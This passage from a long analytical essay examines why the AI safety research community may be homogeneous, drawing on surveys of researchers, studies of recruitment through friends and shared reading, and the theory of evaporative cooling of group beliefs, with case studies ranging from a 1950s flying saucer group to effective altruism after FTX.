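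Berg and colleagues report that men outnumbered women in their sample by almost nine to one. They also describe the sample as 84% male, which fits that ratio only if about 7% of respondents gave some other answer. A representative of MATS, a training program for alignment researchers, said software engineering and physics are about 80% male, so most of the imbalance could come from the disciplines recruits come from. The imbalance is smaller in the wider field. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) drew on 272 experts in AI risks of all kinds, of whom 68% were men and 26% women.

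### Disagreement inside the field

If people in AI safety think alike, they should agree even on questions that their work doesn't settle. Euan McLean asked 17 AI safety experts such questions between March 2023 and February 2024 for *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organization FAR AI. The table counts only people who took a clear position in conversation.

| Position | For | Against |
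|---|---|---|
| The first human-level AI will resemble the large language models of 2023 | 7 | 4 |
| Takeover by a misaligned AI is a plausible route to catastrophe | 7 | 2 |
| Once AI can do AI research, progress will become extremely fast | 4 | 1 |
| Regulation is an important way to prevent disaster | 7 | 2 |
| Reverse-engineering neural networks is among the most promising research | 6 | 2 |
| Campaigning for a pause in AI development is a mistake | 3 | 1 |

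Some of the dissent concerned the field's founding ideas. Alex Turner thought many assumptions behind the takeover story had failed, because language models usually grasp what people mean instead of taking requests literally. Nora Belrose put the chance of a takeover at around 1% and worried more about extreme inequality. Nine of the 17 complained that the field relied too heavily on long theoretical arguments such as those of Yudkowsky and Bostrom.

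McLean chose people partly for the diversity of their opinions, which would exaggerate the disagreement. He also approached staff at MIRI, but none were available, so the interviews lack the people most likely to defend the original view. Four interviewees thought that too many people in the movement defer to a few leaders. McLean favored senior people, who might disagree freely with each other even while newcomers repeat what they hear.

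Severin Field's 2025 survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, allows a very small comparison with other AI experts. Only about ten of the 111 respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that supported Field's work. Their average scores are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them answered the questions about beliefs.

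On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, the seven safety researchers averaged 1.29 on the claim that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, while academics averaged 2.93. An average that low means at least five of the seven strongly disagreed. Their work would have little point if the claim were true. The two groups differed little on whether advanced AI will spontaneously develop a drive to preserve itself, which is a claim about how the danger would arise. The safety researchers averaged 3.71 and the academics 3.35.

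More recent polls found wide disagreement on some questions. For *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?*, CaML, a group that wants AI systems to have compassion for all sentient beings, polled 14 researchers and then readers of the EA Forum on a scale from −5 to +5. The researchers split most over whether additional work on s-risks (risks of astronomical suffering) matters more than additional work on existential risk. Their answers had a standard deviation of 3.2, almost exactly what an even spread over all 11 points of the scale would give. Forum readers split nearly as widely over whether AI safety neglects non-human suffering, but 89% of them wanted developers to train AI systems to be compassionate.

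One commenter objected that about five of the 14 researchers worked mainly on animal welfare or digital minds, so the panel doesn't represent alignment research. CaML also picked questions because they were controversial. The polls therefore can't measure how much the field disagrees in general, though they show that people who share the same forums can disagree sharply about priorities.

Members misjudge their community's views on some matters. AE Studio asked alignment researchers and EAs for their own opinions, then asked them to guess their community's. In early 2024, most alignment researchers didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought their colleagues did. They also expected colleagues to see safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, but most rejected that idea. Two respondents found the questions about compatibility unclear, which may account for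 some of the error. EAs predicted that their community would rank AI and other existential risks as the most promising causes, but it preferred global health and animal welfare.

The researchers did judge very accurately which lines of technical research their colleagues found promising, perhaps because people reveal those preferences through the projects they choose. Opinions about when AGI will arrive are easier to keep private. If the people with the most dramatic views talk the most, as the objectors did in Yudkowsky's fundraising story, both members and visitors will think the field is more uniform than it is.

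### The surplus of firstborns

Birth order can help show what kind of people join a field, because years of work can't change it the way they can change opinions and perhaps personality. Scott Alexander noticed that everyone at transhumanist meetups seemed to be an eldest child, so he added questions about siblings to a survey of his blog's readers. He reports the answers of 7,248 people in *Fight Me, Psychologists*.

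Later-born children are more common in large families, so Alexander compared readers only with others from families of the same size. Of the 2,965 readers with exactly one sibling, 71.4% were the older child, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Of the readers from families with three children, 56.8% were the eldest, compared with an expected 33%. He found the same 71% among readers with one sibling in *Age Gaps And Birth Order Effects* (2019) and in *Birth Order Effects*, which used data from 2020.

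Psychologists had good reason to be surprised, since a study of 377,000 American high school students, described in the World Economic Forum's *Does birth order influence your personality?* (2015), found "uniformly tiny" links between birth order and personality. Alexander replied that a small difference in averages can become a large imbalance among people at the extreme. But other researchers had measured an effect on intellectual curiosity of only about 0.1 standard deviations, and he calculated that with an effect that small, his blog would have so many firstborns only if its readers were all more curious than practically anyone alive. An effect of 0.5 would be enough if readers came from the most curious 3% of the population, and he suspected that personality tests are too crude to detect an effect that size.

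Some commenters wondered whether Alexander's survey had just attracted readers who like surveys. Others replied that if eldest children are keener to answer surveys, that would itself be a birth-order effect. Alexander's 2020 data suggest that the cause is childhood experience rather than biology. Among readers who grew up with only non-biological siblings, 51 were the eldest child in the household and 23 were the second.

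The surplus of eldest children is good evidence that an intellectual community can attract a very unusual set of people before it can change them, but it does little to show that the community attracts contrarians. In popular psychology the eldest child is the conservative one, and Alexander found no effect of birth order on anything resembling conservatism or rebelliousness, though eldest children did score slightly higher on openness.

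Firstborns are also overrepresented among great mathematicians and winners of the Nobel Prize in physics, and the political commentator Hanania, in *Survey Results III Birth Order Effects*, found much the same pattern among his readers. Physics and mathematics are respectable fields, so firstborns are more likely to be drawn to them by a taste for abstract ideas than by indifference to ridicule. Alexander's respondents also had only to read a blog, which carries a far smaller penalty than joining a mocked profession. In 2025, 35% of Alexander's readers said they were not very or not at all worried about existential risk from AI.

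### People and comparisons the surveys lack

All of these surveys relied on volunteers. Field emailed 1,090 people and heard from about 10%. One reader gave up on AE Studio's questionnaire because it was too long, and guessed that the people who finished it were mostly junior and less involved. AE Studio answered that about 80% of respondents had funding for their work and about 75% had been doing it for more than a year. But the company recruited on LessWrong, so alignment researchers at universities who never visit the site had little chance to take part. Those researchers are the most likely to differ from the stereotype.

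When the respondents joined is an even bigger problem for the self-selection argument. Only about 50 of the researchers AE Studio surveyed had been in the field for two years or more, and many of those could have joined after OpenAI and DeepMind had set up safety teams. People who faced the worst of the ridicule before 2015 must be a small minority of the sample, and it leaves out anyone who joined early and then left. The survey therefore mostly describes later recruits, who may differ from earlier ones.

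No one measured the recruits' personalities when they entered. If alignment researchers are more anxious than the public, the subject may have attracted anxious people, or years of thinking about extinction may have made researchers anxious. The 2018 EA Survey has the same weakness, since calm people may have been more likely to join or less likely to leave.

The surveys also lack a proper comparison with ordinary computer scientists. High openness would be unremarkable in almost any group of researchers. Youth would not set the field apart either, since 68% of the AI researchers sampled in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) were 35 or younger. Region of origin might set it apart, since almost half of those researchers came originally from Asia, whereas 87% of Alexander's readers in 2025 were white and at most 13% could have been of Asian descent. Tolerance of ridicule is unlikely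 to explain a gap that large. A much more likely explanation is that the blog spreads by word of mouth among English speakers.

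## Recruitment through friends, forums and shared reading

Word of mouth could explain the make-up of a whole field as well as that of one blog's readership, since a field can grow out of personal contacts and a few shared essays.

### How a field grows from a few founders

A stigmatized field starts with a few founders who talk about the subject to people they know. Some of those people join and talk to their own friends. The founders' friends tend to be close to them in age and to have studied similar subjects, so the second group of members resembles the first. Outsiders don't hear about the field from anyone they trust, so nobody has to turn them away.

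Stigma makes a field rely more on informal recruitment. Someone who wants to become a chemist can find a degree course, journals and job advertisements. Early AI safety had almost none of these, so a person who didn't know anyone in the field or read the right blog had little chance of getting in. Having friends in the field also lowers the social penalty for joining, because at least some people whose opinion the recruit values will approve.

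The earlier model of joining shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the penalty is 3 for strangers but 1 for people with friends in the field. Then 24% of those with friends in the field join, compared with 1.7% of everyone else. Even if only one person in ten has such friends, they make up about 61% of recruits. Recruits with friends in the field have an average tolerance of disapproval 0.92 standard deviations above the public's, compared with 1.75 for those who arrive as strangers. A stigmatized field can therefore recruit fairly ordinary people once it has members whose friends might join.

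Recruitment through friends alone won't keep a field's members distinctive for long. Suppose the founders average two standard deviations above the public on some trait, and the correlation between friends on that trait is 0.5. If the trait doesn't affect who joins, the first round of recruits will average 1 standard deviation above the public, the second round 0.5, and the third 0.25. With a correlation of 0.8, the third round still averages about 1. People generally resemble their friends more in age, education and politics than in personality, so recruitment through friends should preserve a common background much better than a common temperament.

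Shared reading can keep members' beliefs and vocabulary similar even as their backgrounds become more varied, because the hundredth recruit can read the same essays as the first.

### Volunteers and no-shows in Freedom Summer

The classic evidence on personal ties comes from Freedom Summer, a 1964 project that brought mostly white college students from the North to Mississippi to register Black voters. The work was dangerous, and members of the Ku Klux Klan murdered three civil rights workers that June. In 1986 the sociologist Doug McAdam used the project's application forms to compare 720 participants with 241 accepted applicants who withdrew.

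The participants belonged to more organizations than the no-shows, had done more civil rights work before, and had stronger and more extensive ties to other participants. The two groups' attitudes differed much less. Milan (2017), in *Activism and social linkages*, quotes McAdam's 1988 book on the project, where he wrote that the volunteers were "not appreciably more committed" to it than the no-shows. McAdam concluded that attitudes dispose people to act, while organizations and friendships enable them to.

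This study has an advantage over the surveys of AI safety researchers because the applicants filled in the forms before they went to Mississippi, so their experiences there couldn't have changed their answers.

But the comparison doesn't show that attitudes were unimportant. Everyone in it had applied to spend the summer in Mississippi, which most students never considered. When everyone is strongly committed, small differences in commitment can't predict much. The study therefore explains why some willing people went and others stayed home, but explains much less about why they were willing. The finding about earlier activism is also ambiguous, since people who had already joined protests may have been those who minded disapproval least.

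Some people who arrived early at the ideas behind AI safety may never have joined the field. Vernor Vinge, a computer science professor and science fiction writer, set out many of the field's later ideas in a 1993 essay. Yet according to a commenter in a LessWrong discussion with Richard Ngo, Vinge seems never to have joined the early mailing lists or had any contact with people in AI safety. The commenter had begun to worry about an AI takeover after reading one of Vinge's novels as a college freshman in 1994. There was no organized field to join at the time, and the commenter went into cryptography, assuming that plenty of smarter people would work on AI.

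### Friends and religious converts

Religious groups are a closer parallel in that outsiders often find their beliefs bizarre. A 1980 study of personal ties in recruitment to cults and sects, by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge, included data on Mormon missionaries. About one attempt in a thousand led to a conversion when missionaries knocked on strangers' doors, compared with about half of attempts when they met someone at the home of a Mormon friend or relative.

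Those figures exaggerate the effect of friendship. A person who agrees to meet missionaries at a friend's house is usually interested already, whereas most people who answer a knock at the door are not. Stark and Bainbridge still had good reason to conclude that ordinary members did more of the recruiting than missionaries. *Networks and Religion* (2014), a blog post on their work, describes written advice to Mormons to befriend outsiders first, playing down or avoiding religion, and to mention their faith only later. The post adds that David Snow and two colleagues had a similar finding in the same year as Stark and Bainbridge, that successful movements of all kinds recruit mainly through friends and family.

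Greil and Rudy (1984), in *What Have We Learned From Process Models Of Conversion*, examined ten case studies to test an older theory that converts pass through a series of conditions. They rejected some conditions on conceptual grounds and found that others applied only to certain types of group. They singled out two, emotional bonds and intensive contact with members. But case studies of conversion can't show how many people formed such bonds and never converted.

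A more general objection is that people choose friends who are like themselves. A contrarian probably has contrarian friends, so a field that recruits through friendship could end up with the same members as one that selects for temperament. Personal ties would then predict who joins only because friends have similar personalities. McAdam's study doesn't rule this out, since an application form contains little evidence of how much someone minds ridicule. Even with much better data, it is difficult to tell whether people join because their friends influence them or because they already resemble their friends.

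A contrarian temperament can't explain why someone chooses one unpopular cause over another. People who enjoy unfashionable ideas have hundreds to choose from, and most never worked on AI safety. Even if only contrarians were willing to join, chance contacts and reading would largely determine which of them did.

### Routes into effective altruism

The best available figures on how recruits arrived come from the EA Survey, which asks effective altruists where they first heard of the movement and what helped them get involved. The figures cover the whole movement, and only some of its members work on AI.

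| Route into EA | 2014 or 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First heard of EA through LessWrong | 39.1% | under 10% |
| First heard through a personal contact | about 15% | 17.9% |
| First heard through 80,000 Hours, a careers advice group | 3–5% | 15.8% |
| LessWrong was important for getting involved | 44.1% | about 20% |
| Personal contact was important | about 30% | 45% |
| 80,000 Hours was important | about 20% | 59.2% |

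A single forum was thus the largest source of recruits in the movement's early years. *EA Survey 2017 Series How Do People Get Into EA* similarly places LessWrong among the top three introductions for people who joined from 2009 to 2015, but outside the top five for those who joined in 2016. The 39.1% figure may be too high, because it depends on where the organizers found respondents. In 2024, for example, excluding people who had reached the survey through Astral Codex Ten cut the share who had first heard of EA through that blog from 8.4% to 4.6%.

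LessWrong was especially important for people interested in AI. In an earlier round of the survey, it had introduced 26% of those who favored AI and other long-term causes to EA, compared with 12% of all respondents. The two groups differed little in how often they had come through other routes.

Forums and friends also reach different people. In 2024, 7.7% of men and 3.6% of women had first heard of EA through LessWrong, while 15.2% of men and 25.5% of women had first heard of it from someone they knew. A field that recruits heavily through LessWrong will therefore attract more men than one that relies on friends, even if men and women mind ridicule equally.

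Some readers arrived through *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a long fan novel by Yudkowsky in which Harry investigates magic scientifically. Of the 111 people in the 2024 survey who named a book as their introduction to EA, about five (4.5%) named this one. This figure understates the novel's influence, since many of those who cited LessWrong also mentioned it. Readers held parties when Yudkowsky finished the novel, and one participant in the discussion with Ngo thought these had been notably effective at drawing people in.

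The influence of reading is hard to separate from that of friends, because friends recommend books. In 2020 the funder Open Philanthropy surveyed people doing or considering work on the long-term future, most of whom its advisers had suggested. Of 217 accounts of how someone first came across effective altruism or related ideas, 36% involved another person, but the analyst counted a friend as the main route in about 26%. For example, if a friend recommended the novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* and the respondent then spent months on LessWrong, the analyst credited the novel.

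These respondents were typically 20 when they first came across the ideas, and 27% were 18 or younger. No one person introduced more than two of them to the ideas. The founders therefore can't have recruited many of them in person, though many may have joined because of the founders' writing.

Personal contact may matter more for deepening involvement in a movement than for first hearing about it. In 2024, 60.9% of highly engaged EAs said personal contact had helped them get involved, compared with 26.5% of the less engaged. That resembles McAdam's finding, but commitment may also lead to personal contact, since committed members go to more events and make more friends there. Later commitment can't affect how a person first heard of EA, and the gap there was much smaller, with 19.9% of highly engaged EAs and 15.6% of the less engaged first hearing of it through personal contact.

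### What people who prioritize AI have in common

Unlike AE Studio's personality tests, the EA Survey includes a question about contrarian views. Respondents rate their agreement that the movement should "defer to mainstream experts on most topics, rather than embrace contrarian views". In 2022, 23% agreed and 46% disagreed, according to Elsey and Moss in *EA Survey: Cause Prioritization*. Pedersen and Moss, in *EA Survey 2024 Cause Prioritization*, found that people who gave AI risk a high priority were more likely to reject deference. Support for work on biosecurity and nuclear security, both far more respectable subjects, had no strong link to any of the ideas in the survey.

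This is some of the better evidence for the self-selection argument, since the link with contrarian views appears for the cause that people used to mock. But the question is about what the movement should do, so it doesn't measure how well respondents cope with disapproval. The opinion could also result from believing in the danger, since someone whom LessWrong had convinced while most experts dismissed it could hardly keep saying that experts should have the last word.

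Supporters of AI work were also more likely to think that effects on the distant future matter most, that long shots are worth backing, that one should be roughly neutral about risk, and that most of the future's value lies in the experiences of digital minds. In the 2022 data, these four views correlated with one another at 0.21 to 0.47. If tolerance of disapproval were the only thing connecting them, it would have to correlate at roughly 0.46 with each view to produce even the lowest figure, which is much higher than the 0.3 assumed earlier. Shared reading is a more plausible explanation, as is a logical connection between the views, since people who care most about the distant future have more reason to think about digital minds.

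The movement as a whole was far from united on these views. On the importance of the distant future, 46% agreed and 37% disagreed.

Many people also came to favor AI work only after joining EA. In Rethink Priorities' *EAS2019 Cause Prioritization*, 42% of respondents had changed their preferred cause since joining, and 54% of those (about 23% of all respondents) had moved toward the long-term future. Elsey and Moss also describe a smaller follow-up survey in which 57% thought they would probably have joined even if EA had done little work on the cause that interested them most. Someone who joined EA because of malaria nets faced little of the ridicule directed at AI safety when joining. If they later moved into AI safety, they probably had friends by then who already took the subject seriously.

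### A dozen people from one college

The discussion with Ngo was about whether AI safety's early members had been unusually good thinkers or just lucky. Ngo argued that the best thinkers in the field were still disproportionately those who had arrived very early, and that people who need reassurance from others before joining can rarely think clearly about the subject. This is close to the self-selection argument, except that the trait selected for is clear thinking rather than tolerance of disapproval. Another participant agreed and said that none of the later arrivals they most respected had needed outreach. But both were judging by their own taste, so they may have favored people who thought like themselves.

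One commenter replied that about a dozen people who attended their college between 2017 and 2020 now work full-time on AI safety, far more than from other colleges of the same university. The commenter thought an information cascade, in which people rely on the choices of those before them, was more likely than a dozen students each working out the problem alone.

Students at different colleges of one university are usually similar in age and ability, so if temperament alone decided who joined, recruits should be spread fairly evenly among the colleges. But the commenter mentioned this college because its number was striking, and some clusters will occur by chance. The students also arrived after company safety teams and EA careers advice had made the field easier to enter. The commenter suggested there might have been less contagion among people who joined between 2012 and 2016.

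Ngo's own history supports the commenter's view better than his own general claim. He wrote that he had needed "a lot of social proof" before he got involved. By this account, he cared what others thought and joined because enough people around him took the subject seriously.

### The reading newcomers were expected to do

The EA Forum essay on intellectual diversity in AI safety attributes much of the field's like-mindedness to its recent history. It argues that a few people drew a fairly large group's attention to the problem, and the group adopted their assumptions. It also credits those people, since without them the problem might not have been discussed at all.

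The essay's main concern was that people who learn a subject from the same texts may make the same mistakes. If everyone first encounters AI safety through the idea of a sudden leap in an AI's abilities, that idea may influence their intuitions even if they later reject it. As an example, the essay cited Ben Garfinkel's criticism that the classic arguments for such a leap often failed to distinguish a sudden jump to human-level AI from a sudden jump from there to superintelligence.

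Most sciences also expect newcomers to know earlier work, and biologists don't debate Lamarck's theory again whenever a student asks. The author accepted this but thought AI safety was too young, and had too few testable results, for its early texts to be treated as settled. Members were also understandably tired of explaining why one couldn't just unplug a dangerous machine. Expecting newcomers to read first saved time, but it gave people who disagreed with the premises less chance to be heard.

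It is uncertain how many researchers the standard texts persuaded. One EA Forum writer asked people on an AI safety course who already had a background in machine learning what had convinced them. The writer reported that all three who fit the criteria named Bostrom's *Superintelligence* as a deep influence, but someone the writer had contacted then commented that they hadn't mentioned the book. *How to become an AI safety researcher* suggests a broader shared background, since everyone interviewed had studied science, technology, engineering or mathematics, most often computer science. But the interviewees were not a random sample, and such a background is normal for technical research.

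Replies to the diversity essay disputed its premise. One commenter argued that many active researchers, perhaps most, knew Yudkowsky's and Bostrom's views but accepted only parts of them, citing Stuart Russell, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano. Agreement with the founders therefore wasn't a condition of entry. This is a fair objection to the claim that everyone believed the same things, but it doesn't fully answer the essay, which was also about which ideas people encountered first.

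Another reply came from a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and had started on AI safety before reading *Superintelligence*. He knew of MIRI and disliked its approach. He brought different tools from numerical computing, and doubted that the field was as much of a monoculture as the essay suggested. Asked what it had been like to meet AI safety researchers after forming his own views, he said he had started thinking about the subject in detail when he started working with others in the field, so he had no long period of working alone. He soon spent months talking to Christiano.

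## Evaporative cooling: what happens when moderates leave

A field with varied recruits can still become uniform if the moderates leave. The surveys of AI safety researchers covered current members, so they don't show whether the field lost its moderates or never attracted them.

### Yudkowsky's account

The best-known version of this idea comes from the rationalist community. In *Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs*, a December 2007 essay, Yudkowsky asked why cults sometimes seem more fervent after a prophecy fails or a scandal breaks. The usual explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding a belief that clashes with what one has seen or done. According to this explanation, people who have given away everything they own to prepare for the end of the world can't bear to admit a mistake, so they look for new reasons to believe, and each member becomes more fanatical.

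Yudkowsky's alternative doesn't require anyone to change their mind. He had been looking at a computer demonstration of how physicists cool a gas to extremely low temperatures. They hold the atoms in a trap whose barrier is slightly higher than the atoms' average energy. Collisions occasionally give an atom enough energy to escape, and it takes more than its share of the energy with it, so the average energy of the remaining atoms falls.

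Skeptics in a group are like the fast atoms that escape during evaporative cooling. After a shock, the first person to leave is likely to be someone who already had doubts and had been restraining the others. Later discussions are between extreme fanatics and slightly less extreme ones, and the group's consensus settles somewhere between them.

The essay's examples are weak. In one, many followers of the novelist Ayn Rand left with her associate Nathaniel Branden after learning of their affair, and the loyalists who stayed were reportedly more fanatical than the original group. But Rand expelled Branden in 1968, and the philosopher David Kelley led the breakaway toward a more open version of her philosophy some twenty years later. Yudkowsky's other example is closer to AI safety. On a transhumanist mailing list he belonged to, a small group of social democrats insulted every libertarian,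 most of the libertarians left or stopped posting, and the list moved well to the left. He is the only witness, and the libertarians were partly pushed out, so this was not purely self-selection.

### Earlier versions of the idea

Yudkowsky couldn't recall seeing the analogy elsewhere but allowed that someone might have noted it before. The economist Albert Hirschman had made a related argument in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People who are unhappy with an organization can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain, which he called voice. He pointed out that those who care most about quality, and whose complaints would be most effective, are often the first to leave. When demanding parents move their children to private schools, the public schools lose the parents most likely to press for improvement.

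Hirschman and Yudkowsky both describe groups that lose their critics. Hirschman expected the people who care most to leave first, so that the group ends up passive, whereas Yudkowsky expected those who care least to leave first, so that it ends up fervent.

Some readers credit the political theorist Russell Hardin with proposing Yudkowsky's mechanism earlier, in a book on rational choice. The attribution is plausible but hard to confirm. Hardin's best-known idea about extremism is "crippled epistemology", his term for the very narrow range of information that members of extremist groups rely on. It explains why the people who stay keep believing, but it doesn't explain who leaves.

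Intuitions about who leaves first can also be wrong. *Do Cooperators Exit More Readily than Defectors?* reports experiments with a game in which players could cooperate, profit at the others' expense, or quit. Cooperators quit no more often than the players who exploited them, although the researchers had reasoned that cooperators would be more likely to quit if players were self-interested.

### A worked example

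Suppose a group has ten members, numbered by their level of commitment from 1 to 10, so the average is 5.5. At first, members will tolerate being up to 4.5 points below the average, and nobody leaves. Then a scandal cuts that tolerance to 3, and members 1 and 2 leave. This raises the average to 6.5, so member 3, now 3.5 points below it, leaves too. The average rises to 7, and member 4, exactly 3 points below it, stays.

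The average has risen by 1.5 points although nobody's commitment has changed. The variance has fallen from 8.25 to 4, so the group is also more homogeneous. Member 3 left only because members 1 and 2 had.

The result depends heavily on tolerance. With a tolerance of 4, only member 1 leaves and the average rises to 6, but with a tolerance of 2, five members leave and the average rises to 8. In this example, members keep leaving until the gap between the most and least committed is no more than twice the tolerance.

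Newcomers can bring the average back down. After the three departures in the main example, seven recruits with a commitment of 4 would return it to 5.5, and all of them would be close enough to that average to stay. But if the remaining members recruit people like themselves, the average will stay high. Carvalho and Sacks (2023), in *Radicalisation*, modeled an organization that screens out moderates and recruits only radicals. The organization shrinks at first, then grows larger and more extreme.

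Departures at the other extreme can also cancel the shift. Suppose members also leave if they are more than 3 points above the average, perhaps because they think the group has become too moderate. Members 9 and 10 then leave along with members 1 and 2. The average stays at 5.5 and nobody else leaves, but the group is more homogeneous, with the variance down to 2.9.

In a larger group, the size of the effect depends on how many people leave. The results below assume that commitment follows a bell curve and that the least committed members leave.

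| Share of members who leave | Rise in average commitment (standard deviations) | Variance left, if it was 1 before |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.03 | 0.94 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.36 |

These rises are upper limits, since people also leave because of pay, family or illness. Losing the least committed tenth would be hard to notice from the average, but it would remove more than a quarter of the variance in commitment. As with the stigma penalty, other traits change much less. If politics has a correlation of 0.3 with commitment, the same departures would shift the group's average politics by 0.06 standard deviations and remove 3% of the variance in politics.

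### How discussion can harden the people who stay

The physical analogy fails after the departures. Collisions among the atoms left in the trap keep producing new fast ones, whereas conversation among the remaining members of a group may turn doubters into believers.

People who lean the same way tend to become more extreme after talking to each other, an effect psychologists call group polarization. *Extremism and Social Learning* (Glaeser and Sunstein, 2007) reviews the evidence. In one experiment, liberals from Boulder, Colorado, moved left after discussing politics together, conservatives from Colorado Springs moved right, and opinions within the groups became less varied. The median member's opinion before the discussion best predicts which way a group will move. On many of the same questions about risk, American groups became bolder and Taiwanese groups more cautious. When a group loses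 its skeptics, its median opinion shifts away from theirs, so later discussions start from a more extreme position.

Glaeser and Sunstein show that people can polarize while reasoning perfectly well. In their model, people estimate an unknown quantity whose value is 0 on average, and each has one unreliable clue. A person who knows the clue is unreliable will keep their estimate close to 0. When I people share their clues, their joint estimate is

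P₁ × (sum of the clues) / (P₀ + I × P₁)

P₀ measures how strongly people should hold to 0 before seeing any clues, and P₁ measures how reliable each clue is. In the paper's example, P₀ is 4, P₁ is 1, and three people have clues of 0, 1 and 2. Alone, they would estimate 0, 0.2 and 0.4. Together, they would estimate 3/7, or about 0.43, which is higher than any of their separate estimates.

Suppose the group in this example also had two members with clues of −1 and −2. All five clues cancel out, so the full group would estimate 0. If those two members leave before sharing their clues, the average of the individual estimates rises from 0 to 0.2, though nobody has changed their mind. Discussion then moves the remaining three to 0.43. Most of the change comes from the discussion, but the same discussion would have left the estimate at 0 if the two members had stayed.

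People could avoid this mistake by remembering that the members who left probably had reasons to doubt. Glaeser and Sunstein argue that people usually don't correct for this. Their "Credulous Bayesians" treat the opinions around them as independent and representative even when everyone relies on the same sources or the group is lopsided. Listening to more people can then make their beliefs less accurate, a particular danger in a field whose members learned the subject from the same few texts.

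Polarization doesn't show that a group is wrong, since people who suspect that the earth is round will also grow surer by talking to each other. The experiments typically involved brief discussions, so they are weak evidence about how years in a field would affect people's views.

### The flying saucer group

Yudkowsky's essay draws on *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter. The book describes a group around Dorothy Martin, a Chicago-area housewife who predicted a great flood on December 21, 1954, and promised that flying saucers would rescue her followers. The psychologists and several paid observers joined in secret. According to the book, when no saucer came, the committed believers kept their faith and began seeking converts. Yudkowsky noted that one member walked out immediately and suggested that this person was probably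 among the more skeptical.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, went through Festinger's papers, some newly unsealed, and reached almost the opposite conclusion. The group had been seeking converts for months before the flood was due, and afterward it dissolved. In 1955 Martin told a UFO magazine that she hadn't really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. She later attracted new followers under another name, but the 24 volumes of her teachings they compiled don't defend the prophecy.

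The evidence still supports part of Yudkowsky's account. Only eight of the 33 people who attended the group's meetings in East Lansing, Michigan, were heavily committed, according to the 1956 book, and several doubters left before the last deadline. One new follower went out for a drink with her boyfriend and never came back. But there is little sign that the people who remained grew more fervent. An observer who arrived on Christmas Day found no leadership and no recruiting.

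Martin and her two most important followers, Charles and Lillian Laughead, did go on to study alien messages together in Latin America. Kelly found no record that the Laugheads formally recanted, though they too stopped promoting the prophecy. At most, then, evaporation reduced the group to three people.

The researchers' presence makes the case an especially poor test. They and their paid observers made up about a third of the membership, according to The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, and people who are paid to attend don't leave when they lose faith. On the crucial night, Riecken, whom members revered as "Brother Henry", left the house and came back announcing that his doubts had gone. Martin then cheered up and wrote the message that explained why no flood had come.

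Kelly's critics mostly dispute other parts of his argument. In *When Criticism Fails*, Baggio and Amouroux (2026) object to his claim that the psychologists deliberately misled their readers. They point out that Riecken repeatedly told members he had no messages for them, and suggest that his behavior that night was a lapse caused by tiredness at four in the morning. But they accept that Kelly's broader thesis may be right, and they don't claim that the group survived.

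*Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a post co-written by Cindy Harmon-Jones, defends the theory rather than the case study. It argues that the original theory never predicted that beliefs always harden or stay hardened, and cites a 1975 experiment in which some Christians became surer of Jesus's divinity after accepting an article that denied it. If that result is sound, individuals' beliefs can harden without anyone leaving the group, which makes it even more difficult to tell when evaporative cooling is responsible.

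The historian Aaron Gulyas told The Debrief that Kelly should have paid more attention to how Martin's and the Laugheads' commitment to UFOs deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly replied that many people in their circle believed in UFOs, so only continued belief in the prophecy itself would count. That is a fair test of Festinger's theory, but Gulyas's point matters more for evaporative cooling, which concerns how devoted the remaining members are, even if they have dropped one prediction. Still, three people are too few to show much about groups.

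Kelly's companion paper, *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2025), examines other groups. Scholars of new religions have often held that such groups usually survive a failed prophecy, but Kelly argues that they mainly studied survivors, since groups that collapse are harder to find. Even in the published case studies, the group most often came to an end. Of five groups that one influential review presented as survivors, two disintegrated at once and a third lost many members.

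The same bias affects the evidence for evaporative cooling, because groups that shrink to a devout core and carry on attract more attention than groups whose core also gives up. A study of a Baha'i sect found that its failed prediction of an apocalypse reduced the group's conviction and enthusiasm as well as its size. Shrinking therefore doesn't reliably make a group more fervent.

### Banned communities on Reddit

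Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) studied two online communities that moved to their own websites after the discussion site Reddit acted against them. One, r/The_Donald, was for supporters of Donald Trump, and the other, r/Incels, was for men who resented their lack of sexual partners. Both new sites had fewer posts, active users and newcomers than the old communities.

The researchers then looked for signs of toxicity and radicalization in what users wrote. These signs increased among r/The_Donald users after the move, but they did not find the same pattern for r/Incels. The study partly supports Yudkowsky's idea, since both communities shrank but only one clearly became more extreme.

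The increase in the Trump community could also have other causes. Reddit's ban shut out everyone, so the people who followed the community elsewhere were those willing to make an effort, not necessarily the last to lose faith. The new site also had looser rules, so people could post things that Reddit's moderators would have deleted. Users could therefore have sounded more extreme even if the membership and their opinions had stayed the same.

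### Effective altruism after FTX

Effective altruism had its own shock in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the movement's biggest donors, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. A post on the EA Forum on December 12 was titled "EA is probably undergoing 'Evaporative Cooling' right now". Six days later, another post there, which also linked to Yudkowsky's essay, urged readers in its title to be "less trusting of intuitive arguments about social phenomena".

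The collapse of FTX mainly made EA more embarrassing to belong to. Unlike a failed prophecy, it didn't disprove anything members believed about malaria nets or AI. The people with the most reason to leave were therefore those who minded disapproval, not necessarily those who were least convinced.

The earlier model of joining can represent this as a rise in the stigma penalty after people have joined. If the penalty rises from 1 to 2 and everyone reconsiders, about two-thirds of members leave, and members' average tolerance of disapproval rises from 0.92 to 1.32 standard deviations above the public's. A scandal can thus select for tolerance of disapproval even in a movement that people originally joined with little stigma. But even a loss this large barely narrows the spread of tolerance, and nothing suggests that EA lost anywhere near two-thirds of its members.

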